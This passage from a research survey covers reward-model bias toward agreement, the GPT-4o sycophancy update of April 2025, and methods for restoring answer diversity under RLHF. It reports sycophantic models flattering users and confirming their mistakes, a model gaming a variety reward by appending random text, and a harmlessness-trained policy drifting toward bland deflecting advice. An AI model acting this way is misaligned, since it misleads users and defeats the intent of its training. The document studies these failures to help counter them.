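Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from the earlier study by Sharma and colleagues. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models then scored every answer.

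The reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40 percent they gave the agreeing answers the higher average score. A system trained to maximise these scores would therefore learn to confirm many mistakes.

The researchers next applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Some divergence was expected because the same reward model chose the answers, but the result shows that the tilt carries over to answers from another model. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised starting point.

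The tilt may partly reflect style, because the two sets of instructions probably produced different tones as well as different positions, and the researchers didn't control for length or warmth. The reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Not every prompt contains a mistake to correct; one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

Shapira and colleagues propose to prevent the rise by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

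corrected reward = r − λ · A, where λ = β · log( m₁ / m₀ ), or 0 if that is negative

In the worked example, λ is 0.1 × log 148.4, or 0.5. This penalty exactly cancels the agreeing answers' lead, so agreement stays at 30 percent. They prove that this correction gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. The penalty does not reduce any sycophancy the starting model already had.

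Calculating λ for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest a single shared value that prevents a rise on average. Training would also need a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell when the user is wrong, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal during best-of-N sampling. The corrected reward is still one number, so defenders of scalar reward would expect this kind of remedy to work.

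### Agreement before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families for sycophancy after each stage of training, using three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The opinion test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with a user who has described their views, so 50 percent is neutral. ELEPHANT counts answers to requests for personal advice that validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a questionable premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

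| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
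| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The base models already agreed with the user about 72 percent of the time on the opinion test, perhaps because text that opens with a person's views usually continues with similar ones. Most of the later increase on ELEPHANT came with supervised fine-tuning.

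DPO made Tulu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to echo a user's opinion, so it is hard to give a single verdict on preference training. Both effects are compatible with the covariance result, because the reward can favour correction on one kind of prompt and agreement on another. The largest late increase in agreement was nearly 12 points, for Olmo 3 on the opinion test. It occurred during reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where raters' liking for agreement can't be the direct cause.

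Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and used it to score each dataset for sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning examples scored about as high as preference examples in two of the three model families, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. But the number of examples is only a rough guide to their influence, because preference training learns from the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones.

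Training on approval may also have shaped the fine-tuning examples, because preference-trained frontier models wrote a sizable portion of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. A small model that imitates a larger one could inherit its sycophancy as well as its narrow habits.

An AI judge can introduce the bias without any human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that they expected to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with GRPO on each set of instructions, and on a second set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent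 of cases, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on the opposite values. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, but was still far smaller than the jumps the closed-form solution allows. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was combining many rewards when it produced the best-known sycophantic model, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI recognized the problem by April 27, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

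OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that the model had therefore drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It also wrote that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), reinforcement learning already used several reward signals, which covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published guidelines and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

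A weighted sum shows how this can happen, though the numbers here are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights. Suppose the primary reward scores correcting the user 0.5 higher than agreeing, while the thumbs reward scores agreeing 1 higher. If the thumbs reward has 10 percent of the weight, correcting leads by 0.35 overall, and at β = 0.1 a model that started out agreeing 30 percent of the time ends up agreeing about 1 percent of the time. If the thumbs reward has 40 percent of the weight, agreeing leads by 0.1, and the same model ends up agreeing 54 percent of the time. Using several rewards doesn't by itself stop a model from learning to agree more, because training favors whichever answer has the higher weighted total.

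User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. In a trial before release, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward.

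### Five rewards against sycophancy

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) designed a set of rewards to prevent sycophancy. They argue that an ordinary reward model does not distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring the evidence. Each of their 800 training topics has two opposing sets of evidence. For example, one passage reports good results from a universal basic income and another reports high costs. A student, an economist or a Nobel laureate then asserts that the policy works and asks the model what it thinks.

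The researchers first recorded how the model answered with the same evidence and no pressure. A second network, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, compared each later answer with that baseline. The reward had five terms:

- Pressure resistance rewards an answer for not contradicting the baseline.
- Context fidelity rewards it for following from the baseline.
- Position consistency rewards it for taking the side of the evidence when the user takes the other side.
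- An agreement penalty counts against hedging and against echoing the user's opinion.
- Factual correctness applies only to mathematics and physics, and uses the same formula as context fidelity.

GRPO trained the policy on a sum of these terms with fixed weights, so the policy still learned from one scalar reward. The method is therefore evidence that a better scalar can reduce sycophancy, although the paper attributes sycophancy to scalar rewards.

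To check that the terms did different jobs, Mohsin and colleagues removed each in turn from the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Term removed | Measure that worsened most | With all terms | Without this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Change of answer under pressure (lower is better) | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| Context fidelity | Match with the baseline (higher is better) | 0.182 | 0.093 |
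| Position consistency | Difference between answers to opposite evidence (higher is better) | 0.421 | 0.243 |
| Agreement penalty | Hedging and echoing (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | Match with the baseline (higher is better) | 0.182 | 0.152 |

These results are partly circular, because the measures use the same network and much the same formulas as the rewards. In the paper's main text, a high match with the baseline counts as good, but in an appendix it counts as a sign that the model ignores the evidence. For Llama 3.1, the results on factual and opinion questions are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

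The tests on questions from Sharma and colleagues are more convincing because training had not used that kind of pressure. Across five models, the share of answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion fell by 16 to 17 points. In Llama 3.1, it fell from 71.5 to 55.0 percent. Even the best model still followed the suggestion more than half the time. On ELEPHANT, emotional validation and indirectness improved by 11 to 18 points, but the models didn't get better at challenging a false premise or at moral judgments. Mohsin and colleagues compared their trained models with the originals, so part of the gain may come from the training examples rather than from dividing the reward into five.

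An early version of the training failed because the model began to give very short, hedged answers, which all scored about the same, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. A minimum length, supervised fine-tuning beforehand and a fairly heavy KL penalty (β = 0.2) fixed this.

### Sycophancy in current models

Recent models are still sycophantic, though how much depends on the test. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no trend over time. Some users' plans are good, so a one-sided answer isn't always a fault, but it is unlikely that every model should lean towards support.

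Models differ more on tests of whether they hold their position. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash reversed its stance on 5.3 percent of topics and the much older Mistral 7B on 55.7 percent. More capable models generally reversed less often. But newer versions aren't always less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

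Counting how often a model changes its answer can mislead if the model would have changed it anyway. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore pairs each test conversation with a control that differs only in what the user says. The researchers tested eleven commercial models this way, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### A different answer for each user

Sycophancy could in principle be a form of averaging, if models gave everyone the mild encouragement that most people like. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues helps distinguish the two. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim that called for correction or caution, and sent them to 14 models. Without any background, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent.

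The researchers then put a one-paragraph profile of the same person before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. This part of the effect is therefore tailoring, because a model that aimed at the average user would respond similarly to both profiles.

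Some of the effect seems to come from personal conversation in general. A long earlier conversation with an invented person raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points even when that conversation was not the current user's, while a long series of mathematics, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.5 points.

Shapira and colleagues' measure of raters' bias fits this pattern because it can be positive both for prompts that support a policy and for prompts that oppose it. Balancing the opinions in a dataset therefore wouldn't remove the bias.

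This complicates one of the remedies OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o update, which was to give users more control and more personalised behaviour. Choosing a tone could let people avoid a default they dislike. But giving a model more information about its user also gives it more to agree with. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile from the model when a question calls for factual correction.

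## Whether variety returns when the single reward is kept

If the single reward were the main cause of sameness, variety should not return while training still uses it. In most of the experiments below, at least some variety returned when researchers changed the size of the reward, the penalty, or the comparisons the model learns from, sometimes with little loss of quality. These methods mainly help answers that the reward already rates highly, and do much less for answers that score low because raters disagreed about them.

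### A bonus for rare good answers

To cancel the imbalance that equally good answers inherit from the starting model, GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives the rarer answer a bonus of just the right size. In each batch of sampled answers, the training program treats an answer as good if its reward reaches a threshold τ. It picks the good answer that the starting model finds most probable, called the anchor z, and gives every good answer y the reward:

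new reward = r(z) + β · ( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

Answers below the threshold keep their old reward.

In the earlier example, the starting model gives two good answers 90 and 10 percent of the time, and at β = 0.1 the rarer one needed a reward 0.22 higher for an even split. MARA adds that 0.22. If both answers have a reward of 1, the common one is the anchor and stays at 1, while the rare one gets 1 + 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.22. Their weights in the closed-form solution, 0.9 × e¹⁰ and 0.1 × e^12.2, are then equal, so the best policy gives each answer half the time. At β = 0.01, a bonus of only 0.022 produces the same even split.

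A good answer's own reward doesn't appear in the formula. Café names worth 5.0 and 5.1 therefore become equally common if both pass the threshold, but a name that barely passes becomes just as common. The choice of τ decides how much quality a developer gives up. τ can be a fixed number when a checker scores the answers, but for a reward model GX-Chen and colleagues used an upper percentile of each batch's rewards.

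In a test that asked models to pick 1 or 2 at random, ordinary training nearly always produced a model that settled on one number. With MARA, many runs produced a model that gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

The results for open-ended writing were weaker. The researchers added MARA to RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model. They then used a second reward model to score its answers to a separate set of creative questions.

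| Training | Reward on training prompts | Reward from the second model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA barely reduced the reward, and the second reward model scored its answers higher. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose a little, though each count has a standard error of about 0.25. Semantic diversity, which the researchers measured with embeddings, stayed as low as after ordinary training. This may be because MARA evens out the probabilities of texts rather than ideas. If a thousand wordings of one idea and ten wordings of another all pass the threshold, an even spread over texts gives the first idea 99 percent of the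 output.

Drug design showed a similar pattern. On one task, a model that writes molecules as text found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules using MARA, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, a standard method. But MARA's molecules did not cover more structurally separate groups, measuring 59 compared with REINVENT's 67.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues aim to cancel the extra reinforcement that common outcomes get during learning. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward of an outcome o by its current probability:

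scaled reward = r(o) / p(o)

The training program estimates p(o) from a group of attempts at the same prompt. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give one right answer and 4 give another, and each attempt has a reward of 1. The estimated probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing the reward by these gives a score of 1.33 to each attempt with the common answer and 4 to each attempt with the rare one. The scores for each answer then add up to 16, so the common answer loses its advantage.

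Without a KL penalty, the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. If nine café names are worth 5.0 each and The Daily Grind is worth 5.1, The Daily Grind gets 10.2 percent of the suggestions and each of the others gets about 10.0 percent. A poor name worth 2.5 would still get half as many suggestions as a name worth 5.0, so bad answers need rewards close to zero. A checker that gives 0 for a wrong answer meets this condition, but a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't, because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would turn rewards of 2 and 1 into 12 and 11, which changes a two-to-one split into a nearly even one.

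The method did very well on HypoSpace, a benchmark where several hypotheses fit the same evidence and researchers know the full list. The trained models' samples recovered these shares of the valid hypotheses:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

This measure doesn't show how many of the attempts were wrong, so it leaves the cost in accuracy open.

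On one of the two drug-design tasks that GX-Chen and colleagues also used, Sinha and colleagues found 29 percent more good molecules than REINVENT did. On the other they found 1,478 to REINVENT's 1, but that comparison is suspicious. In GX-Chen and colleagues' test of what appears to be the same task, REINVENT found 100 good molecules in about 1,400 evaluations, while in Sinha and colleagues' test it hadn't found that many after 5,000. REINVENT was probably set up differently in the two tests.

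The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. If a model writes 16 stories and no two match word for word, each has an estimated probability of 1/16 and the scaling changes nothing. In the grid experiment, the researchers counted which goal the policy reached, not which path it took. The policy kept going to both goals equally often, but it still used only a few of the paths to each. On the causal task, recovery ranged from 18 to 44 percent, depending on the group size and the minimum allowed for an estimated probability.

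### Two weights in place of one

Soft preference learning, a method from Slocum and colleagues, gives the KL penalty's entropy bonus and its pull towards the starting model separate weights:

J(π) = E[ r ] + η · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is high when it spreads probability over many answers. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy gives answers that the starting model finds improbable. If η equals β, this is the standard objective. The best policy is:

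π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/η) · exp( r(y)/η )

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives A 90 percent of the time. With the standard objective, the best policy gives A 99.8 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and 93 percent at β = 1, the latter mostly because the starting model already favored A. With η = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy gives A 65 percent of the time, close to the raters' split.

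The formula is equivalent to taking the ordinary trained policy, raising the probability of each complete answer to the power β/η and rescaling. This resembles raising the sampling temperature, except that temperature acts on one token at a time, and a single improbable token can ruin a whole answer. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF and asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model kept writing about Dr. Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced other names but also strings of nonsense, while soft preference learning with η at twice β varied the names and relatives and kept the prose mostly coherent.

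The researchers compared the methods on nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature on all nine, and on six it also beat sampling methods that filter out improbable tokens.

Quality still fell as η rose, and the best results came well below η = 1, the value that would reproduce the split among raters, including their mistakes. In the researchers' mathematics tests, which used models trained on AI comparisons, setting η to 1.1 times β raised the share of the hardest school problems solved within 128 attempts from 49 to 58 percent. On easy problems, it lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 34 to 24 percent. When both methods also filtered out improbable tokens, the results on hard problems were mixed.

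More varied answers aren't necessarily less cautious. In a test on political statements, soft preference learning with η at twice β made the model's positions vary more between answers. But its sample answer on whether to support one's country right or wrong still included the view that loyalty "should be balanced with a critical perspective", and the DPO model's answer was similar.

### A different divergence

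*The Choice of Divergence* changes how the penalty measures distance from the starting model. Before training, the model tries each problem eight times. If it nearly always succeeds (at least six times, for a Llama model), training ignores the reward for that problem and only penalises the model for ceasing to give its original correct answers. The other problems use the reward with no penalty. With forward KL as the penalty, this amounts to training the model on its own correct solutions. Another version uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the starting model and the model being trained symmetrically.

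All the rewards were verifiable. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on Bird, a benchmark of database queries. Spider is a second query benchmark that the training didn't use. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved by the model's most probable answer, then the percentage solved within 16 attempts.

| Penalty | Bird | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 / 75.0 | 71.0 / 93.2 |
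| None (GRPO) | 58.5 / 67.7 | 73.0 / 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 / 71.8 | 71.0 / 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 / 71.6 | 77.4 / 85.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 / 72.4 | 76.0 / 84.1 |

On Bird, forward KL did no better than reverse KL, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the type of divergence matters less than the target it produces. On Spider, forward KL preserved more of the model's range of outputs than reverse KL did. That gain may come partly from applying the penalty only to selected problems, since the reverse KL baseline appears to have applied it to all of them.

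None of these versions solved as many problems within 16 attempts as the untrained model. When the researchers applied both the Jensen-Shannon penalty and the reward to every problem, the share solved within 16 attempts rose to 76.6 percent on Bird, slightly above the untrained model's. But the accuracy of the most probable answer fell to 57.4 percent, below plain GRPO's. *SAGE* (2026) states that attempts to weaken or replace the usual KL penalty often lead to reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt.

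### Rare winners and common losers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's formula but changes the comparisons used for training. Developers who build comparisons from a model's own answers usually pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The new method takes a group of answers with scores near the top and a group with scores near the bottom, then uses the rarest answer in the first group as the winner and the most common answer in the second as the loser.

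The setting ρ determines how large the groups of possible winners and losers are. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30 percent, answers scoring at least 7 can win and answers scoring 3 or less can lose. Rarity can be measured by how improbable an answer is under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by an AI judge.

The first test asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, it called more than a tenth of them Astrid. Every correctly formatted answer received a reward of 1 and every other answer received 0, so most of the comparisons taught the model to prefer rarer answers. The researchers measured variety as the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid answers. The average was 24 percent before training, 8.5 percent after DPO on freshly sampled answers and 54 percent with the new method. Nearly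 all the answers were still valid, and a separate reward model scored them about as highly as before.

In a second test, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title, and a reward model judged the lists. At ρ = 30 percent, the new method produced 74.6 percent more distinct words than DPO, with a reward 6.4 percent lower. The paper's abstract calls this an increase in "story diversity", but the gain was much smaller when the original Llama model turned the lists into story paragraphs. Paragraphs based on the new method's lists contained 15 percent more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their reward was about 2 percent lower.

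### Scoring answers as a group

A reward can also depend on the other answers to the same prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains a model to sort answers by meaning, so that new wording alone doesn't count as variety, and combines this measure of variety with a quality reward. On five benchmarks, models trained on the combined reward wrote better and more novel answers than models trained on quality alone. In a second set of tests, they also solved more problems, on the first attempt and over many attempts.

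Rewarding variety directly can lead a model to exploit the reward. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that received one reward for correct answers and another for variety. It learned to give the correct answer first and then add random text. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore rewards variety only if an answer passes a quality threshold, and subtracts penalties for known tricks. It measures an answer's variety by its distance from the most similar other answer in the group. If seven of eight café names are nearly identical, only the eighth gets a large reward for variety. If the measure were average distance, the other seven would also get some reward for differing from the eighth.

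In set reinforcement learning, as *SPIRAL* (2026) describes it, the training signal is still a single scalar, shared by all the answers in a sampled set.

### Answers with low rewards

The evidence is stronger for rewards that a program can compute than for human preferences:

| Method | Tests with computed rewards | Tests with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | Picking 1 or 2; molecules | Creative questions, with a reward model |
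| Inverse probability scaling | HypoSpace; molecules | None |
| Soft preference learning | None | Chat, with human comparisons; mathematics, with AI comparisons |
| *The Choice of Divergence* | Database queries; mathematics | None |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | Invented people | Story keywords, with a reward model |

The successes with computed rewards show that training on a scalar doesn't have to produce sameness, but they don't identify what caused it. If raters overrate familiar text, MARA removes that advantage among answers above the threshold, because it ignores their individual scores. It would therefore work whether maximisation or the raters' taste caused the narrowing. It can't help an unusual answer that the raters' taste pushes below the threshold. By Zhang and colleagues' main estimate of typicality bias, an answer a tenth as probable as its rival loses 1.3 points of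 reward.

Disagreement among raters can do the same. In the Pell Grant example, answers that mention the grant lose 80 percent of comparisons with answers that don't, which puts their reward 1.39 lower. At β = 0.1, a policy that started with an even split would mention the grant about once in a million answers. MARA leaves this unchanged if its threshold is above those answers' reward. Lowering the threshold would let them through, along with any bad answer that has the same score, because the score doesn't record why an answer lost. The same problem applies to ρ in Diverse Preference Optimization.

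MARA can restore variety more easily when the gap in reward is small. When most raters loved either terse or florid answers, the middling style led by only 0.20. Setting MARA's threshold slightly more than 0.20 below the top score would make all three styles equally common.

Slocum and colleagues' method can go further, because when raters compare two answers, the reward still reflects the share who preferred each. With η at 1 and a small β, the college chatbot would mention the grant in about 20 percent of its answers. But if the prompt doesn't reveal a student's income, the chatbot would mention the grant at random, so only about a fifth of low-income students would get the information, along with about a fifth of the students who don't want it.

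## Whether several rewards do better than one

Using several rewards could preserve information that a single number loses. Each reward could represent a different group of people, such as students who need the Pell Grant and students who don't, or a different quality of an answer. But most methods combine the rewards into one number before each update, a step known as scalarisation, so the result depends heavily on how they combine them. When people disagree, separate rewards help most if the model also has information about who the user is.

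### What a weighted sum can reach

The usual way to combine several rewards is a weighted sum. In an earlier example, a balanced answer scored 0.45 for both candour and tact, a blunt one scored 1 for candour and 0 for tact, and a soothing one scored 0 and 1. No choice of weights could rank the balanced answer above both of the others.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative improves one score without lowering another, and the Pareto front is the set of all such outcomes. *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out that a weighted sum of the scores selects only the ends of the front where it bends inwards. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) likewise calls weighted sums mathematically limited, whatever the weights.

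However, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that this limit does not apply to policies that can choose at random, as language models do. A policy that gives the blunt answer half the time and the soothing answer half the time averages 0.5 for each quality, which beats the balanced answer on both. Mixtures like this fill in any inward bend, so every Pareto optimal policy has the highest weighted score for some choice of weights.

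This doesn't help a user who asks once, because half of users get an answer without tact and the rest get one without candour. A developer who wants every answer to be balanced still needs a rule such as rewarding each answer by the lower of its tact and candour scores.

Weights also give poor control over the mixture. With equal weights, the blunt answer, the soothing answer and every mixture of the two have the same average total. If one weight is even slightly larger, the best policy always gives the same answer. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible. Leaving out a small constant, the quantity to minimise is:

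largest of λᵢ · ( best possible average for score i − actual average for score i )

With weights of 0.75 for candour and 0.25 for tact, the best policy is blunt 75 percent of the time.

A KL penalty keeps the model from giving only the extreme answers. If the three answers start out equally common and the rewards are weighted equally, the balanced answer makes up 23 percent of the output at β = 0.1 but only 0.3 percent at β = 0.01. Strongly optimising a weighted sum can therefore make a model less averaged.

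Other methods look for better weights or avoid fixing them in advance. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights to cover the Pareto front evenly. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) turns training on several rewards into a convex problem with an exact solution, and tests this approach on models of up to 7 billion parameters. According to *SURF*, methods that follow the gradients of several rewards typically find only one solution per run, so the developer still gets a single compromise.

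### Making a sum work like "and"

A weighted sum lets an excellent score for one quality make up for a bad score for another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, prevent much of this by transforming each reward before adding it:

u(y) = log σ( r(y) − r(reference) )

Under Bradley-Terry, σ(r(y) − r(reference)) is the probability that a rater prefers the answer y to a chosen reference answer. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities, one for each quality, gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgments of each quality are independent, that product is the probability that the answer is good in every respect.

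In the paper's example, one answer beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total. After the transformation, their probabilities of being good on both counts are 0.81 and 0.45, so training at β = 1 multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by 1.8, and training at β = 0.1 multiplies it by about 400.

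The transformation also reduces the effect of small differences between good answers. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. At β = 0.1, training on the raw reward multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about ten billion, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.1. Training on the transformed reward therefore barely changes the relative probabilities of answers well above the reference.

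Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness on Anthropic's comparisons, then used both to train a small PaLM 2 model. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. It also did better when optimisation was weak and the policy had little chance to exploit errors in the rewards, which suggests that the "and" rule itself helped.

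In another of their experiments, a policy trained on the raw harmlessness reward became blander as it moved further from its starting point, giving increasingly similar answers to different questions and often advising users to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Transforming the reward made this advice much less common. The experiment used only one reward, so the improvement came from limiting the gain from very high scores rather than from adding a second criterion.

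The method requires a sensible reference. For harmlessness, the researchers used replies such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for each prompt. Using the logarithm without a per-prompt reference made results worse.

### Mixing models after training

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, leave the choice of weights until after training. They train one copy of a model on each reward, starting from the same pretrained model, and then average the copies' parameters:

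θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

Changing the λs, which add up to 1, produces a new mixture without further training. With four rewards and weights in steps of one tenth, there are 286 weightings. Training on a weighted sum would take 286 runs to cover them all, while this method takes four.

The researchers trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The averaged models got better combinations of scores than choosing at random between the two specialised models would have. They nearly matched many models trained separately on weighted sums of the two rewards. On a measure of the whole set of trade-offs, where lower is better, the averaged models scored 0.367 and the separately trained models 0.340. On Reddit posts, the averaged models did slightly better, at 1.176 compared with 1.186.

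The method therefore makes trade-offs easier to explore but doesn't clearly improve them. It lets users choose a balance between rewards that developers would otherwise fix for them. Each copy of the model still trains on a single reward, so it can lose variety in the usual way. The tests measured rewards but not variety.

### Rubrics and the final sum

Many developers now split the reward for open-ended tasks into a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares adding up weighted marks for each criterion with having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score.

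*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. For example, a rubric for medical advice might give 4 points for the correct dose and 1 point each for six matters of style. A stylish answer with the wrong dose scores 6 out of 10, while a plain answer with the right dose and one point for style scores 5. The paper considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns a group's credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

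The type of mark matters too. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that counting passes and failures produces many ties. This could preserve variety, because under a KL penalty the best policy keeps tied answers in the same proportions to each other as in the starting model. But if every answer passes, the model can't learn anything more from the marks, so *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between a model's answers.

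Even with a rubric, the training algorithm receives the weighted total, not a separate gradient for each criterion (*Rubric-Grounded RL*, 2026). Some information can be lost at this point. GRPO, for instance, calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example with two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the attempts total 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If they total 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better attempt passed both tests.

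GDPO normalises the rewards separately before adding them, which doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41. It did better than GRPO in tests of tool use, mathematics and programming. On competition mathematics problems, it raised a small DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy by up to 6.3 percent and kept more of its answers short. These tests measured correctness, format and length, not variety.

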